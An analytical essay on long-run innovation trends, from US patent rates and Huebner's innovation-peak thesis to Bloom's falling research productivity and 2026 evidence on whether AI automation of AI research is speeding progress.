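Americans' patents per person passed their 1916 peak by 2013 at the latest, when FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021) shows 133,593 patents for inventions alone, or 423 per million people. John Smart, who ran a non-profit organisation that studied accelerating change, had expected this. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reported Smart's calculation that newer data already put the rate at 95 per cent of its old peak. The Patent Office's table suggests that this was too high, since the best year up to then, 2001, reached only 84 per cent, but Smart was right to expect a rise.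 The rate has slipped since 2020, and patenting overall has levelled off. Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, counted about 325,800 invention patents granted to applicants from all countries that year, close to the annual total since 2021.

Huebner's patent evidence for a limit has failed, because the series fell by more than half and then climbed well above its old peak, which a bell curve does not do. The rise doesn't show that Americans are more inventive than they were in 1916, since the number of patents also depends on what the law allows and how much a patent is worth in court. Critics of the American system argue that changes in the 1980s and early 1990s strengthened patents and led the office to grant them too freely, which could account for part of the rise. Sanders (1962), in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, judged patent statistics unsatisfactory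 even as a crude measure of inventiveness, and if he was right, they were also poor evidence for a peak in 1916.

Patent counts also don't measure importance. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research, includes a study by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. They scored a patent as more disruptive when later inventors cited it without also citing the older work it built on, a sign that it had displaced that work. The average patent became less disruptive over the period, even as patents per person rose.

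*The Innovation Paradox* (2023) also cites Luo and Wood's finding that the number of patents per inventor has fallen. If patents per resident rise while patents per inventor fall, inventors must make up a growing share of the population. For the United States, that would be the opposite of what Modis suggested for the world. It would also mean that patenting grew because more people took it up, which is little evidence of whether inventing has become easier. Output per researcher is a more direct measure of that.

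### Machines as inventors

Smart accepted Huebner's finding but explained it differently. In his view, innovation is passing from people to machines, where it goes unnoticed. Computers now do much of the work of designing a car and organising its production, and nobody records the steps as inventions. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but their technology is very different. Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate, and that anything the chroniclers of technology don't notice is "probably a minor event".

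His reply is reasonable for any single hidden improvement, but less so for thousands of them together. Drexler's measures of capability would capture such gains, because the price of a calculation falls whether or not anyone lists the inventions behind it. Smart's explanation, however, can hardly account for a decline that began in 1873, long before computers designed anything.

Huebner allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology. People now receive far more information than they can process, so sending them more will not make them more inventive. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, made the related argument that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. Huebner listed inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, including artificial intelligence, better ways to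 filter information, improvements to the brain and genetically engineered intelligent organisms.

If the limit is the human brain, machines that can invent would remove it, and the decline since 1873 would be little guide to what happens afterwards. If most of the worthwhile inventions already exist, such machines would mainly find the remaining ones sooner. Even then the limit might move, because Huebner defined it by cost, and cheap machine labour could make unprofitable projects profitable. His data can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict the same falling rate per person as long as people do the inventing.

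## Gordon, Bloom and the falling productivity of research

Economists usually measure technology by its effect on output, not by counting inventions as Huebner did. Their most common measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used. If a factory makes 10 per cent more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 10 per cent.

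Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, but about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the first rate multiplies TFP by 2.6 and the second by 1.4. He argues that growth slowed because electricity, indoor plumbing and the car changed almost every part of life and could do so only once, while computers have mainly changed entertainment and communication.

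Inventions take a long time to affect TFP. Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, after they had reorganised around electric motors. Slow growth since 1970 therefore doesn't show that the latest inventions are unimportant. But slow growth is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the pace of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, the pace would have risen about twentyfold between 1970 and 2014, and very little of the rise appears in output.

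Gordon expects growth to stay slow, and he has a bet on it with Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The bet doesn't test TFP directly, because output per hour, or labour productivity, also rises when workers get more equipment.

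The bet is still open. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG (2026), puts labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 per cent a year, a rate at which Brynjolfsson would lose. Growth reached 2.7 per cent in 2024 (Marketplace, 2025). Gordon and Hassan Sayed had already dismissed an earlier surge during the pandemic as coming from businesses whose employees could work from home. They put underlying growth at a steady 1.4 per cent, according to AEI, another think tank. In early 2026, a colleague wrote in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory.

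Neither outcome would look much like a singularity. After ten years, output per hour would be 15 per cent higher at Gordon and Sayed's rate and 20 per cent higher at the rate in the bet.

### The effort behind the growth

Slow growth could mean that people are doing less research or that research is achieving less. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated the two with a simple formula:

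growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The OECD explains that Bloom and colleagues calculate this number by dividing total research spending by a scientist's wage. A company that spends $100 million on research where scientists earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 400 and spends the rest on equipment.

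Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by a steady 35 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. Keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to the American Economic Association, which published the paper. Research productivity has therefore fallen to about one eighteenth of its level then, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year.

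Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1960, while research productivity has fallen by 4 to 6 per cent a year, according to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*. The results for medicine were more mixed. For the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year, which halves it every 14 years.

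Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the paper, objected to measuring progress in percentages. Going from 32 million times the original transistor density to 64 million is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors. But percentages are the right measure for testing whether growth is hyperbolic.

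### Are ideas the problem?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the cause of the decline. Bloom and colleagues relate research spending directly to growth, while Fort and colleagues examine two steps, from spending to ideas and from ideas to growth. They use 45 years of data on American firms and measure ideas by patents. They find that patents per unit of research spending have risen, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. They also find that the growth patents don't account for has declined.

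Patent counts don't measure importance, so patents per dollar can rise even while important ideas get harder to find. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, from 2025, partly answers this objection, since it found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents either. The steady link between patents and productivity also suggests that patents haven't become worthless.

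The dispute matters for anyone who expects AI to supply millions of extra researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right, more researchers are what the economy needs, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce many more ideas without the economy growing much faster, because something else is holding firms back. That would be a weaker obstacle to rapid progress in AI itself, because an AI company can put a new idea straight into its next model.

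### Harder ideas and runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses Bloom's findings to argue against runaway self-improvement. This kind of singularity requires each generation of AI to improve the next and growth to accelerate for a long time. He says good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chip makers needed 18 times the research effort to keep growth constant, so he sees little reason to expect self-improving machines to accelerate.

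But chip companies had to hire their extra researchers, and there are only so many people to hire. A self-improving AI would provide its own. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out an equation that makes it possible to compare the two effects:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

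Now suppose that AI does the research and S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every advance raises the growth rate, and the curve is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, technology keeps advancing but at a falling percentage rate.

The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β and measure how many times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when r exceeds 1. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, even if r exceeds 1, so Thorstad's premise that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with acceleration. His conclusion also requires β to be larger than λ.

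In Bloom's data, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled 4.2 times (an 18-fold rise). Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5. Taking λ as 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips but 3.1 for the whole economy.

| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| r (with λ = 1) | 5 | 0.32 |
| Effect on the growth rate when A doubles and S keeps pace | × 1.74 | × 0.23 |
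| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.57 | 4.3 |

If a technology with the returns of chips first doubled in two years, the next doubling would take 14 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.7 years. A technology with the returns of the whole economy that first doubled in 40 years would take about 170 years to double again. A variant calculation in which scientists' wages rose one percentage point a year faster lowers β for the economy to 2.5, which raises r only to 0.4.

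The two results differ so much partly because doubling the transistors on a chip is much easier than doubling what the whole economy produces from the same inputs, since the economy also includes haircuts and house building. Neither case is a good model of self-improvement, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do the work of twice as many chip designers, and doubling TFP doesn't double the number of scientists.

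AI software fits the assumption better, because developers who make it twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) concluded that r for AI software is probably somewhat above 1, though their uncertainty extends well below 1. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI fall on both sides of 1 depending on the kind of software, and the estimate for the chess program Stockfish is below 1. Because these estimates are so close to the threshold, Bloom's findings can't settle whether progress in AI software would accelerate.

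### The need for computing power

More researchers may not help much if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

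This also makes acceleration harder to sustain. If computing power is fixed, total research effort grows only in proportion to A^0.55, so sustaining acceleration requires 0.55 × r to exceed 1. This raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.8, which is above what Eth and Davidson consider most likely. In practice computing power can grow, but adding more takes time and money, so a software explosion lasting only months would have to rely largely on existing computing power.

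Some ideas also bring big gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, developers would lose some of the gains they now get from such methods. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

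The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the whole loop. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but two months later METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported some signs of it.

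### Signs of acceleration in 2026

One came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. The figures cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

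This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also gives Anthropic's own loss curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar log-perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training. AI progress was therefore not slow in the years when the graph shows little improvement.

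The steep part may also include delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Spread evenly from late 2022 to November 2026, the total improvement is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indices also show no break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

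The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

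The speed-up has at least two other possible explanations. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason and coding agents were still weak. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later.

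### Faster progress with less productive research

Even if AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, research productivity may have fallen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the doubling would take. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which didn't speed up, so software would have had to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

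Ten times the labour for two or three times the software progress means each unit of labour achieves only 20 to 30 per cent of what it did before. Bloom's measure could give a different result because it is based on spending rather than work done. AI labour that costs almost nothing would add little to the effective number of researchers, while computing power for experiments would add a lot. If progress doubled, research productivity would fall by a third if research spending tripled relative to wages, but rise by a third if that spending grew by only half.

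A company can speed up for a while by spending more, but self-sustaining acceleration requires each improvement in AI to lead to a larger one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's results make this more likely, mainly because better models seem to have added more research labour than he expected. The results are also evidence against the most extreme view of the computing bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. They don't rule out a milder bottleneck that limits progress to several times its present pace, and Davidson thinks the outcome "could still go either way".
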